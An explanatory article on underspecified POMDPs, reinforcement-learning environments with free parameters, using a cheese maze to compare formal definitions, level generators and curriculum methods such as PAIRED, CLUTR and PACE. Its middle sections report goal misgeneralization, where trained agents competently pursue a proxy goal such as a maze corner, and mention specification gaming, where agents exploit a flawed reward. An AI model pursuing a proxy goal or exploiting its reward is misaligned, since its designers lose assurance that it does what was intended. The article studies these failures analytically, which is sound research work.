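# Underspecified POMDPs: a formal model of training environments with free parameters

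## What is a training environment with free parameters?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward behavior that brings more reward. It usually acts in a simulator, called the training environment. Most simulators have settings, such as the layout of a maze or the friction of a floor, that someone must choose before a run can start. When an environment's rules are fixed but these settings are left open, the open settings are its free parameters. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced a formal model of such environments, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process (UPOMDP), which adds one element to an older model, the POMDP.

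### A mouse in a maze

One example, adapted slightly from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), can introduce all the vocabulary. A simulated mouse stands on a 13-by-13 grid. Some squares are walls and one holds cheese. At each step the mouse tries to move up, down, left or right, but it can't pass through walls or leave the grid. An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which earns a reward of 1, or after 128 steps, with no reward.

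The *agent* is the mouse, or more precisely the program that picks its moves, and its *actions* are the four moves. The *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what can happen next. In a single maze the walls and the cheese don't move, so the state is just the mouse's position and the number of steps left. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The rule can be random, so the mouse might go left at a certain junction 70% of the time. Training changes the policy but not the maze.

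To compare policies one needs a score. The usual one adds up the rewards of an episode but counts late rewards for less, by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is the score it can expect:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ is the reward for the second, and E is the average over everything random in the maze and the policy. With γ = 0.99, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its tenth move scores 0.99⁹, or about 0.91, and one that reaches it on its fortieth move scores about 0.68. A policy that does each half the time has a value of about 0.79. Without the discount, all three would score 1, and training would not favor the short path. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives another interpretation of γ, in which the discounted sum equals the expected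 undiscounted reward if every step had a 1 − γ chance of ending the run.

If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and the agent always knows the state, the maze is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

### When the mouse sees only part of the maze

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show their agent the whole grid at every step, while the agent in the navigation tasks of Dennis and colleagues sees only a patch of the grid. If the mouse also saw only a patch, the maze would be a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). Dennis and colleagues write a POMDP as a tuple ⟨A, O, S, T, I, R, γ⟩, whose seven parts completely specify the environment. In the table, Δ(S) is the set of probability distributions over states.

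| Part | What it is | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | the set of actions | up, down, left, right |
| O | the set of observations | every patch of squares the mouse might see |
| S | the set of states | every position the mouse might occupy |
| T: S × A → Δ(S) | the transition function, which gives the chances of each next state | one square in the chosen direction, unless something blocks the way |
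| I: S → O | the observation function | the patch visible from each position |
| R: S → ℝ | the reward function | 1 at the cheese, 0 elsewhere |
| γ | the discount factor | a preference for short paths |

Definitions vary slightly from author to author. Kaelbling and colleagues allow the observation to be random and to depend on the last action as well, so their definition can model a sensor that makes errors. The tuple above also lists no starting state, though an episode needs one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues include a distribution over starting states in their version, but they call it I, which could confuse anyone reading the two papers side by side.

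To a mouse that sees only the patch around it, two stretches of corridor can look identical even though the cheese lies to the left of one and to the right of the other. If its policy used only the current patch, the mouse would have to do the same thing in both places or choose at random. To do better, it needs to remember what it has seen and done. POMDP researchers summarize this memory as a *belief*, a probability for each state given everything observed so far.

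Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into the wall at either end leaves the agent in place. The agent starts with a belief of one third on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started on square 2, it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point is now much less likely. The updated belief is 0.1 on square 1, 0.45 on square 2 and 0.45 on square 4. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief in square 4 rises to about 0.74. The moves and observations together nearly locate the agent, though no single observation does. The belief captures everything in the agent's past that would help locate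 it, so a policy can choose actions from the belief alone.

### What the designer leaves open

So far we have described a single maze, and a mouse that trains in only one maze may learn only one route. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that without a diverse training environment, learning algorithms tend to memorize simple sequences of actions, which fail as soon as anything changes. A designer who wants a mouse that can search mazes in general therefore fixes the rules (the moves, the reward, the step limit) but leaves open where the walls stand, where the mouse starts and where the cheese lies.

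θ denotes one complete choice of these settings, and Θ is the set of all possible choices. Fixing θ gives one ordinary environment, called a *level*. A policy π can do well in one level and badly in another, so its value, V(π; θ), depends on θ as well as π.

Leaving parameters free spares the developer from listing every level the mouse should be ready for. Each of the 169 squares can be wall or floor, which gives 2¹⁶⁹ layouts, roughly 7 followed by fifty zeros, before counting the possible positions of the mouse and the cheese. Real tasks can be even harder to list. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a bin in a warehouse. The objects can lie in many arrangements, some on top of others, and the developer may not know which ones are typical. Listing all the cases that matter could be impossible, they argue, and even a developer who knew them all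 would need a great deal of time to say how often each should come up in training. It is much easier to say what can vary, which here is the positions of the objects. Dennis and colleagues also grant that the approach may be unnecessary where the designer has an accurate model of the test environment or can easily list the important cases, as in many games.

Something still has to fill in the open settings for each episode. Drawing them at random, the obvious method, can leave gaps in what an agent learns. Jaques and Dennis (2021), in *PAIRED*, describe an agent that trained on many grids with randomly scattered obstacles, then failed to find a goal in a plain layout of four rooms because it had not learned to walk around walls. Random scattering could have produced the four rooms during training, but it hardly ever produces long unbroken walls.

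### Learning to go to the corner

That agent lacked a skill. A mouse can also have all the skill it needs and put it to the wrong use.

Suppose that in nearly every training level the cheese is in the top-left corner. The designer's *true goal* is for the mouse to reach the cheese, and the reward function rewards exactly that. "Go to the top-left corner" is a *proxy goal*, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues define as a different reward function that makes similar behavior optimal in most training situations and radically different behavior optimal in some new ones. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner. A corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse then make equally good moves and collect the same reward, so training doesn't correct either one. If the cheese is in the middle of the maze instead, which the same paper calls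 a distinguishing level, the corner-seeker goes to the corner and stays there until its 128 steps run out. It scores 0 unless the cheese happened to lie on its route.

Langosco and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. They changed a maze game from Procgen, a collection of video games with program-generated levels, so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. After training an agent on this version, they tested it in mazes with the cheese at a random spot. The agent navigated the mazes well, but it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning competent behavior in new situations that serves a goal other than the one encoded in the reward.

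*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. In specification gaming, the better-known failure, the designer writes a flawed reward and the agent exploits the flaw. The corner-seeking mouse's reward had no such flaw. The mouse always earned it by eating cheese, but the training levels did not determine what goal it was pursuing when it did so.

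One of Shah and colleagues' cases shows why this differs from ordinary incompetence. An agent in a three-dimensional world must visit colored spheres in the right order, and in training it can follow an expert that knows the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it past every obstacle, collecting one penalty after another. It scored well below the 0 or 1 it would usually have gotten by doing nothing or moving at random.

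The two groups define the term slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward in the new environment. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task there, which they provisionally test by asking whether a little further tuning would produce the right behavior. If a mouse still could not find cheese in the middle of a maze after such tuning, they would count that as a failure of capability. The stricter definition seems better for the maze, since it distinguishes a mouse that pursues the wrong thing from one that cannot reach the right thing.

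Neither definition implies that the mouse has a picture of the corner in its head. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires only behavior that looks like a good solution to some task, not a desire or an inner representation of a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) supports this caution. It examines one of the networks from Langosco and colleagues, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In some mazes the mouse passed the cheese and went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. "The mouse learned to go to the corner" is therefore fair as a summary of a tendency, but not as a description of a single fixed aim.

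### Where the model comes from

Operations research has long studied decision processes with unknown parameters. Silver (1963) wrote an MIT doctoral thesis on them, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. A decade later, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* treated the problem both as a game, in which the unknown probabilities turn out as badly (or as well) as possible for the decision maker, and in Bayesian form, with a probability distribution over the unknowns. Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, developed the worst-case game and connected it to robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in the model. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, stated the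 practical motive, which is that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of those are often far off. In work of this kind, the unknown parameters mostly represent what the designer does not know about the system the policy will control.

Roboticists began to vary simulator settings deliberately. In *domain randomization*, which Dennis and colleagues trace to work by Nick Jakobi in 1997, the simulator repeatedly draws new settings, in the hope that the real world will look like another variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized textures, lights, camera position and stray objects in crude simulated images. A detector trained only on these images located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters. It learned from labels rather than rewards, but the method carried over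 to reinforcement learning. Separately, researchers on environment design had asked how to change an environment to influence an agent's decisions or raise the value it can reach. Dennis and colleagues combined these lines of work in 2020. They included the open settings in the definition of the environment as the set Θ, named the result the UPOMDP, and described domain randomization and worst-case training as two rules for choosing from Θ. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Dennis, studied when training produces a mouse that goes to the cheese rather than the corner, using a version of the UPOMDP in which the agent sees the whole level.

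## What exactly is an underspecified POMDP?

To turn a POMDP into an underspecified one, Dennis and colleagues add one item to the tuple and one input to one of its functions. The new tuple is

⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

The addition is Θ, the set of possible settings, and the other seven parts carry over from the POMDP. Of the functions, only T changes:

T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S)

In an ordinary POMDP, the state and action determine the probability of each next state. In an underspecified POMDP, these probabilities also depend on a setting θ. Suppose the mouse tries to move right. If θ has floor on the next square, T gives probability 1 to the mouse moving there, and if θ has a wall there, T gives probability 1 to the mouse staying where it is. The environment is underspecified in the sense that these probabilities are undefined without θ. Each choice of θ gives a fully specified POMDP.

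The tuple also contains no probabilities for the members of Θ. How often each one comes up in training depends on the level generator, which a designer can replace without changing the environment.

### One setting per episode or one per step

In the maze, a single setting holds for the whole episode, but Dennis and colleagues also allow θ to differ at every time step. In their example of a simulated robot, θ represents the extra forces that push on the robot at each moment. Fixing a whole sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …, with one entry per step, yields one particular POMDP. At step t, the simulator takes the state sₜ, the agent's action aₜ and the setting θₜ, and draws the next state from T(sₜ, aₜ, θₜ). The functions R and I give the reward and the observation.

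An ordinary POMDP has the same transition function at every step, but here the transition probabilities shift whenever θₜ does. Including the step number in the state fixes this. The pair (s, t) then leads to (s′, t + 1) with the probability that T(s, a, θₜ) assigns to s′, and this rule is the same at every step. The state of the cheese maze already includes the number of steps left, so it doesn't need this change.

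Dennis and colleagues tried both time-varying and static parameters. In one experiment, the agent controlled a hopper, a simulated robot that moves by hopping, while a second program learned to add a torque at each joint at every time step. In their navigation tasks, the second program placed the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time, but it finished before the agent's first move, so the obstacles stayed fixed while the agent acted. Static parameters like these are equivalent to a sequence that repeats a single θ, and the later definitions compared below all use one θ per level.

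That choice loses little generality, because a designer can always treat an entire sequence as one setting and have T use the entry for the current step. However, the number of possible settings can become very large. If a force can take only two values and an episode lasts 128 steps, there are 2¹²⁸ sequences, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A fixed sequence also can't react to the state. To model a gust that comes only when the robot leans to the left, each setting would have to be a rule that maps states to forces.

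### Where later papers put θ

The 2020 definition, read strictly, does not quite fit the maze. The navigation tasks vary the agent's starting square, the goal and the obstacles that the agent sees. But the definition, like the POMDP tuple, lists no starting state, and its observation and reward functions don't take θ as an input. Later papers filled these gaps in different ways.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) adds a distribution over starting states that depends on θ. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) does the same and states that all levels share the reward function and the discount factor. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also let θ set the starting state, but they remove the reward from the tuple and supply it separately. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues,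 2025) lets the reward vary from level to level. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) does too, but gives every level the same starting distribution. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a system in which language models write both environments and policies as Python code, has the most permissive of these definitions, allowing θ to affect the transitions, the observations and the reward.

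| Definition | Starting state depends on θ | Transitions depend on θ | Observations depend on θ | Reward depends on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | no distribution listed | yes | no | no |
| Beukman and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cho and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | yes | yes | none needed: the policy sees θ and the state | kept separate |
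| Monette and colleagues | yes | yes | no function listed | yes |
| Liu and Chen | no | yes | no | yes |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | no distribution listed | yes | yes | yes |

The symbols also vary between papers. Monette and colleagues write λ for a level and Λ for a set of levels, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues use Λ for a probability distribution over levels.

### Differences that are only notation

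Beukman and colleagues note that in their mazes the level determines where the goal and the obstacles are, while the reward function stays the same. The same function can give a reward in the corner of one maze and in the middle of another because the state includes the goal's position.

In the cheese maze, write the state as a pair (m, c), where m is the mouse's square and c is the cheese's square, and leave out the walls and the clock for brevity. The reward function is

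R(m, c) = 1 if m = c, and 0 otherwise.

The setting θ sets c in the starting state, and no action changes it. The same R can therefore give the reward wherever the cheese is, whether in the corner or the middle. Monette and colleagues would instead leave c out of the state and make the level an input to the reward. The mouse would get the same rewards for the same moves in either version.

This trick works for any function in the tuple. If the state includes a copy of θ that the transitions leave unchanged, every function that depends on the state can also depend on θ. To supply the missing starting distribution, the episode can begin in a blank state from which the first transition, whatever the action, takes the mouse to the square that θ specifies. This delays every reward by one step and so multiplies every value by γ, but it doesn't change which policy is better. The rows of the table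 therefore describe the same families of environments, provided that the agent's observations exclude the copy of θ wherever the agent could not see θ before.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, object to this kind of copying. States with different settings never lead to one another, so the enlarged model splits into disconnected parts, and they argue that it generalizes less well than a model with separate transition probabilities for each setting. The enlarged model also wastes space. With two settings and n states, its table of transition probabilities has 4n² entries per action, at least half of them zero. These are reasons to prefer one notation when writing a learning algorithm, but both notations describe the same set of possible environments.

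A similar point applies to the spaces of actions and observations. The tuple has one O for all levels, but Sygkounas and colleagues give each level its own. In their grid mazes, an observation is a list of n × n × 3 + 2 numbers, where n is the width of the grid, so an 8-by-8 maze gives 194 numbers and a 16-by-16 maze gives 770. The tuple still fits if O contains lists of every length. Their policies are programs that can read all of these lists, unlike a neural network with a fixed number of inputs.

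### Differences that matter

Definitions differ in whether the policy sees θ, and no change of notation removes that difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a policy as a function π: Θ × S → Δ(A), so it can follow a different plan for each θ, and they call this version an underspecified Markov decision process, or UMDP. In their cheese maze, the agent receives a 15-by-15 grid with three yes-or-no entries per square, which show the walls (including a border around the maze), the mouse and the cheese, so it sees everything relevant. In Beukman and colleagues' definition, the policy depends only on the history of its observations and actions.

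Beukman and colleagues use a pair of T-mazes to show how a policy can do worse when it can't see θ. In each maze, a corridor ends at a junction, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. The goal is in the left arm in one level and the right arm in the other, but the agent's observations don't reveal which level it is in. If we ignore the discount, a policy that sees θ can score 1 in both. A policy that doesn't see θ and turns left with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1 in the first level and 1 − 2p in the second. These add up to 0, so changing p to raise the expected reward in one level lowers it by the same amount in the other.

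It also matters whether the goal can vary with θ or whether a single rule, such as "reach the cheese", expresses what the designer wants in every level. The last column of the table is a poor guide to this, because once θ is in the state, a "shared" reward function can encode anything, including a reward for reaching the cheese in half the levels and the corner in the rest.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues keep the reward separate so that they can consider several goals for the same environment. When the cheese is in the middle of the maze, for example, the corner-seeking mouse scores high under the proxy goal and usually 0 under the true one. If the goal could change with θ, going to the corner would be right in some levels, and we would have to determine which ones before calling the mouse's behavior a mistake. A varying goal makes sense for an agent that should carry out different instructions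 in different levels, but one intended goal throughout seems better for studying whether an agent has learned the wrong goal.

Where a model puts randomness is easier to overlook. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) restates the 2020 tuple with a transition function that returns a single next state, whereas Dennis and colleagues use a probability distribution. One can always make transitions deterministic like this by including the outcomes of all coin tosses in θ, but doing so changes what counts as a level. Suppose a coin toss decides which arm of the T-maze holds the goal. If the toss is part of the starting distribution, there is one level, and the best expected value any policy can achieve is 0. If the result of the toss is part of θ, there are two levels, and in each of them some policy scores 1. The agent's experience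 is the same in both models, but an agent that turns left half the time is optimal in the first and falls 1 short of the best attainable value in each level of the second.

### How many levels the cheese maze has

For the cheese maze we can count Θ exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require the mouse and the cheese to start on two different squares, neither of them a wall. Every other square can be wall or floor. That leaves 169 squares for the mouse, 168 for the cheese and two options for each of the remaining 167 squares:

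169 × 168 × 2¹⁶⁷ ≈ 5.3 × 10⁵⁴

The count includes mazes that no policy can solve, because there doesn't have to be an open path from the mouse to the cheese. It also includes many settings whose differences have no effect on any policy's value. For example, if the mouse starts in a corner and both neighboring squares are walls, it can't move, so every policy has a value of 0 regardless of the rest of the maze. There are 4 × 166 × 2¹⁶⁵ such levels, or about one in 171, and each is a distinct member of Θ.

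The cheese is in the top-left corner in one level out of 169, or about 3.1 × 10⁵² levels. Even among the mazes where the mouse can reach the cheese, nearly all have it somewhere else. Θ therefore contains an enormous number of counterexamples to the rule that the cheese is in the corner. A mouse can still learn to go to the corner if the generator almost always puts the cheese there, because the mouse then rarely sees the counterexamples. The definition of a UPOMDP allows such a generator.

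In practice Θ may be infinite, since a parameter such as the friction of a floor can take any value in a range. Beukman and colleagues restrict their proofs to finite environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume finite sets for simplicity, which guarantees, among other things, that each level has a best policy.

### Contextual, hidden-parameter and robust models

Several older models also describe a family of decision problems with some part left unspecified. The closest is the contextual Markov decision process of Hallak and colleagues. Their example is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. These facts make up the context. They stay the same during a visit and influence how the visitor responds, but the website may not have access to them. Each context c selects a complete MDP with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution. Within each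 MDP the agent always sees the state, so only the context can be hidden. In a UPOMDP the state can be hidden too, so the mouse may not know where it is standing.

Later authors have largely closed this gap. *C-IDS* (2026) defines a contextual POMDP in which each context also has its own observation function. With a finite set of contexts, this is a UPOMDP with static parameters. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses a video game with program-generated levels as its example of a contextual MDP. Authors also disagree about whether the definition should include a probability distribution over contexts. Hallak and colleagues let the environment choose the context at random, adversarially or in any other way, whereas *NASimJax* (2026), which presents a simulator for practicing computer break-ins, includes a distribution from which each episode's context is drawn. In *Reinforcement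 Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022), the context can change during an episode, but the changes follow a Markov chain, so the probabilities of the next context depend on the current one. In the 2020 definition by Dennis and colleagues, θ can also change during an episode, but its sequence does not have to follow a Markov chain.

A hidden-parameter MDP has an unobserved quantity, such as the weight of an object that a robot must lift, that alters the transitions. Unlike a UPOMDP, it includes a prior distribution over that quantity. The prior is useful because the agent must infer the hidden value from what happens and then act on it. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) takes a similar approach but lets the hidden factors, such as wind or a moving target, change over time. It proves that four consecutive time steps can be enough to recover the distribution of such a factor,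 up to a relabeling of its values. The proof assumes that each value affects the transitions in its own way. The two T-mazes don't satisfy an assumption of this kind, since nothing the agent observes before it chooses an arm depends on where the goal is.

Robust MDPs, the worst-case models that Nilim and El Ghaoui studied, allow a whole set of transition functions. The efficient methods for solving them rely on a property called rectangularity: the uncertainty about one state and action must be independent of the uncertainty about every other. Free parameters usually violate it. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) spells out why. If one parameter appears in the transition probabilities of two different state-action pairs, then choosing its value constrains both at once. (That paper also abbreviates its models as UMDPs, but there the U stands for "uncertain".)

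A wall in the maze is a parameter of this sort. It blocks the mouse from entering a square from any of up to four neighboring squares. A rectangular model would treat each entrance as a separate unknown, so it would have to allow for a square that the mouse can enter from the left but not from above. An adversary could then close off whichever side the mouse approached from, and planning against the worst case would mean preparing for mazes that can't exist. Keeping the walls consistent avoids this, but the worst-case problem is then intractable in general, as Hallak and colleagues note for contextual MDPs, where fixing one transition probability fixes all the others.

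## How do level generators turn free parameters into training levels?

The set Θ contains every maze the rules allow, but an agent trains in one maze at a time. A *level generator* is a procedure, usually a program with a random seed, that outputs one member of Θ each time it runs. The *level distribution*, written Λ, gives the probability of each output. An *environment policy* assigns a level distribution to each agent policy, so the levels can change as the agent learns.

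The cheese maze shows how these four things differ, though people often call all of them "the environment." With the same Θ, one generator might put the cheese in the top-left corner 999 times in 1,000, while another might draw uniformly from Θ, which puts it there one time in 169. An environment policy over the same Θ might start with the corner-heavy distribution, then place the cheese elsewhere more often once the mouse heads for the corner regardless of where the cheese is.

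Dennis and colleagues define an environment policy Λ as a function from agent policies to distributions over Θ, or over sequences of settings if θ can vary within an episode. Domain randomization is the special case in which Λ(π), the distribution assigned to agent policy π, is the same for every π.

### How a seed becomes a probability

Suppose a barrier with three gaps separates the mouse from the cheese, and the only free parameters are whether each gap holds a wall. Θ has eight levels, and the mouse can reach the cheese in all of them except the one with three walls. Here are three possible generators:

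- The coin generator flips a fair coin for each gap.
- The count generator draws the number of walls, from 0 to 3 with equal chances, and then picks that many gaps at random.
- The placement generator puts a wall in a random gap three times, and it may pick the same gap again.

| Level | Number of such levels | Coin | Count | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no walls | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| one wall | 3 | 1/8 each | 1/12 each | 1/27 each |
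| two walls | 3 | 1/8 each | 1/12 each | 2/9 each |
| three walls | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/9 |

The count generator produces the impossible level twice as often as the coin generator. The placement generator never produces the fully open barrier, even though that level belongs to Θ.

A computer program makes these choices by putting a seed z through a fixed calculation g. The same seed always gives the same level, so all the randomness comes from the draw of the seed:

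Λ(θ) = Pr[g(z) = θ]

The count generator, for example, could run on twelve equally likely seeds. Three would give the open barrier, three would give the blocked one, and the other six would each give a different level. Sampling seeds uniformly would then sample levels non-uniformly.

The word "uniform" can mislead for the same reason. A uniform draw from the Θ of the full cheese maze makes each of 167 squares a wall with probability one half. Nearly every maze has between 64 and 103 walls, which often leaves no path to the cheese. Researchers usually randomize the objects rather than each square. Azad, Gur and colleagues (2022), in *CLUTR*, generate random grids by drawing the number of obstacles uniformly from 0 to 50. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, place a wall on a random square 100 times, with repeats allowed, and get about 74 walls on average. Both methods count as random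 sampling, but the *PACE* method gives much denser mazes.

### Written rules, fixed seeds and stored levels

A hand-written procedural generator builds some structure into every level. One common type of maze program carves corridors so that exactly one route connects any two squares, so all its mazes are solvable and none has an open room. Wave function collapse, a method from game design, fills a grid so that every small patch matches a patch in some example level. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) applies it to the video game Lode Runner, using three-by-three patches. Language models can also write generators, as in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) and the work of Sygkounas and colleagues.

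A designer can also train on a fixed list of seeds, which makes runs repeatable. However, a short list can omit rare levels. Suppose one level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, and the designer trains on 200 seeds. The chance that the list includes no such level is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Training longer on the same list won't help, because it only repeats the same 200 levels.

Replay methods score each new level from a random generator, keep the highest-scoring levels in a buffer, and return to them during training. One of many scores researchers have tried is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level, so levels that the agent solves half the time score highest. Yuan and colleagues describe a 2025 method that plays each level before and after a training update and scores the level by how much the agent improves. Their own method, PACE, avoids the extra play by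 measuring how far an update on the level would move the weights of the agent's neural network.

The resulting distribution can be very concentrated. PACE keeps 1,000 mazes and replays them according to rank. With its settings, the ranking rule alone gives the top maze about a quarter of the replays and the top ten about 60%. A second rule brings back mazes that the agent hasn't seen for a while. The level distribution changes whenever the scores change, even though the random generator stays the same.

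Editing methods also make small changes to levels. ACCEL is a well-known editing method. In the version that Yuan and colleagues tested, levels begin as empty rooms, and random edits add or remove walls or move the goal. Over many edits, the rooms can become complicated mazes, even ones that a random generator would almost never produce in one go.

### A designer that learns to place objects

The generator can itself be a program that learns. In PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced along with the UPOMDP, a designer builds each maze and two agents try to solve it. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is allied with the designer. The designer's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which estimates the protagonist's regret.

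In *minimax* training, the designer is rewarded for the protagonist's failures, so it can wall off the goal. In PAIRED, an impossible maze gives the designer no reward because both agents fail. Its reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, and among these, easier mazes give more reward. In these experiments, an agent that reaches the goal on step M of at most T scores 1 − 0.9M/T. With T = 250, if the protagonist fails, the designer receives 0.964 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 10 steps, but only 0.64 for one that takes the antagonist 100 steps. As the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the designer has to find harder ones.

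The PAIRED designer takes as input the unfinished maze, the current step number and some random numbers, but not the protagonist's policy. It adapts only because training changes its own network, so its level distribution depends on the whole history of training, whereas an environment policy in the formal sense depends only on the current agent. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* comes closer to the formal definition. Its designer uses the agent's scores on 10 or 15 fixed test levels to choose the next training level.

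The designer's method of building mazes strongly affected which mazes agents learned to solve. Dennis and colleagues tried two methods. In the one they adopted, the designer places one object at a time, choosing among 169 squares for each and adding at most 50 walls. In the other, it goes through the grid square by square and chooses among four options: agent, goal, wall or nothing. If it picks the agent or the goal again, that object moves to the current square. The second method can produce every maze that the first can, and others with more walls, but the mazes that agents learned to solve under it had an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the first.

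Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained designer using the four options more often builds impossible mazes, so the agents learn nothing and the designer gets no useful feedback. Another possible cause is that the untrained designer tends to place the agent and the goal close together. Each new placement of the agent or the goal replaces the previous one, so only the last counts. If the designer picks each option a quarter of the time, then by a short calculation both end up in the bottom row about 95% of the time, on average only four squares apart. Training would have to change this tendency before the designer could build a long route. Under either explanation, we can infer little from Θ about where a designer's search will start.

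### The 2020 maze results

Dennis and colleagues then compared PAIRED with minimax training and uniform random placement, and tested the agents in mazes drawn by hand. The two hardest were Labyrinth and Maze, which require long routes between continuous walls. They did five training runs for each method, with ten trials per run in each maze.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
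| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
| Uniform random placement | 0% | 0% |

All three methods used the same kinds of free parameters, so the difference came from how they chose the settings. The random mazes did not get harder as the agent improved, and the minimax designer was not rewarded for keeping its mazes solvable. PAIRED's mazes began with short paths and few walls and gradually became more complex. Dennis and colleagues also noticed that the small patch visible to a PAIRED agent often looked like part of a maze, though the designer had not been given a description of one.

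The comparison was good evidence that the choice of generator can matter, but weaker evidence for PAIRED in particular, since later experiments gave a very different ranking.

### Searching a compressed space of levels

A PAIRED designer has to learn how to build a sensible maze while also learning which maze the agent needs next. Azad and colleagues separated these tasks in their method CLUTR. They first trained a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each level into a short list of numbers z and then rebuilds the level from z. For one of the navigation experiments, they trained it on 10 million random grids, without any agent having to play them. The designer then picks z in a single step, and the decoder, the half of the network that rebuilds levels, turns z into θ. The decoder corresponds to g in the notation above, but the designer learns to choose z instead of drawing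 it at random.

This avoids redundant descriptions of the same level. If the designer lists obstacles one at a time, it can describe the same four-block wall in 24 different orders, and a set of 50 blocks in 50! (about 3 × 10⁶⁴). Azad and colleagues sorted the obstacles in their training data so that each layout had one standard description. When they left the data unsorted in a car-racing task, performance fell by 31%, even though the autoencoder had ten times as much data and five times as much training. When they let the decoder keep changing while the designer learned, performance fell by 29%. Both results support keeping the map from z to θ simple and fixed.

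CLUTR's agents solved 45% more test mazes than PAIRED's in one comparison and 35% more in another. In car racing, CLUTR beat plain random sampling by 38% but did 14% worse than a replay method that used randomly generated tracks. Azad and colleagues acknowledge that random generators can do better than learned ones, but leave open when that happens.

### What later experiments found

By 2026, uniform sampling had become a much stronger competitor. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, 2026) and Yuan and colleagues both trained agents on random mazes and tested them on Labyrinth. The table gives the solve rates, with a range where the researchers tried a method with several ways of scoring levels or choosing when to train on them.

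| Level generation | Dennis and colleagues | Mead and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random placement | 0% | 51% | 68% |
| Learned designer, whole maze in advance | 40% | 4% | not tested |
| Replay of stored mazes | not tested | 45–88% | 72–75% |
| Edits of stored mazes | not tested | 68–86% | 61% |
| Learned designer, maze built during play | not tested | 98% | not tested |
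| PACE | not tested | not tested | 94% |

The learned designers in the second row differ in that Mead and colleagues' version uses a score from a single agent instead of an antagonist. They also tested PAIRED itself and found that, across all their test mazes, it did about as well as uniform sampling.

It isn't clear why random mazes work so much better now. More training can't be the whole reason, because Yuan and colleagues used about 246 million steps, while the original PAIRED results took 3 billion, according to Azad and colleagues. Wall density may have helped, since mazes with 74 walls contain more narrow passages than mazes with 50 or fewer, but neither 2026 paper isolates that effect. Bad luck in 2020 also seems an unlikely explanation. Yuan and colleagues' ten runs varied so widely that most must have solved Labyrinth either nearly always or hardly ever. But even if each run had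 only a 68% chance of success, five failures in a row would happen about 0.3% of the time.

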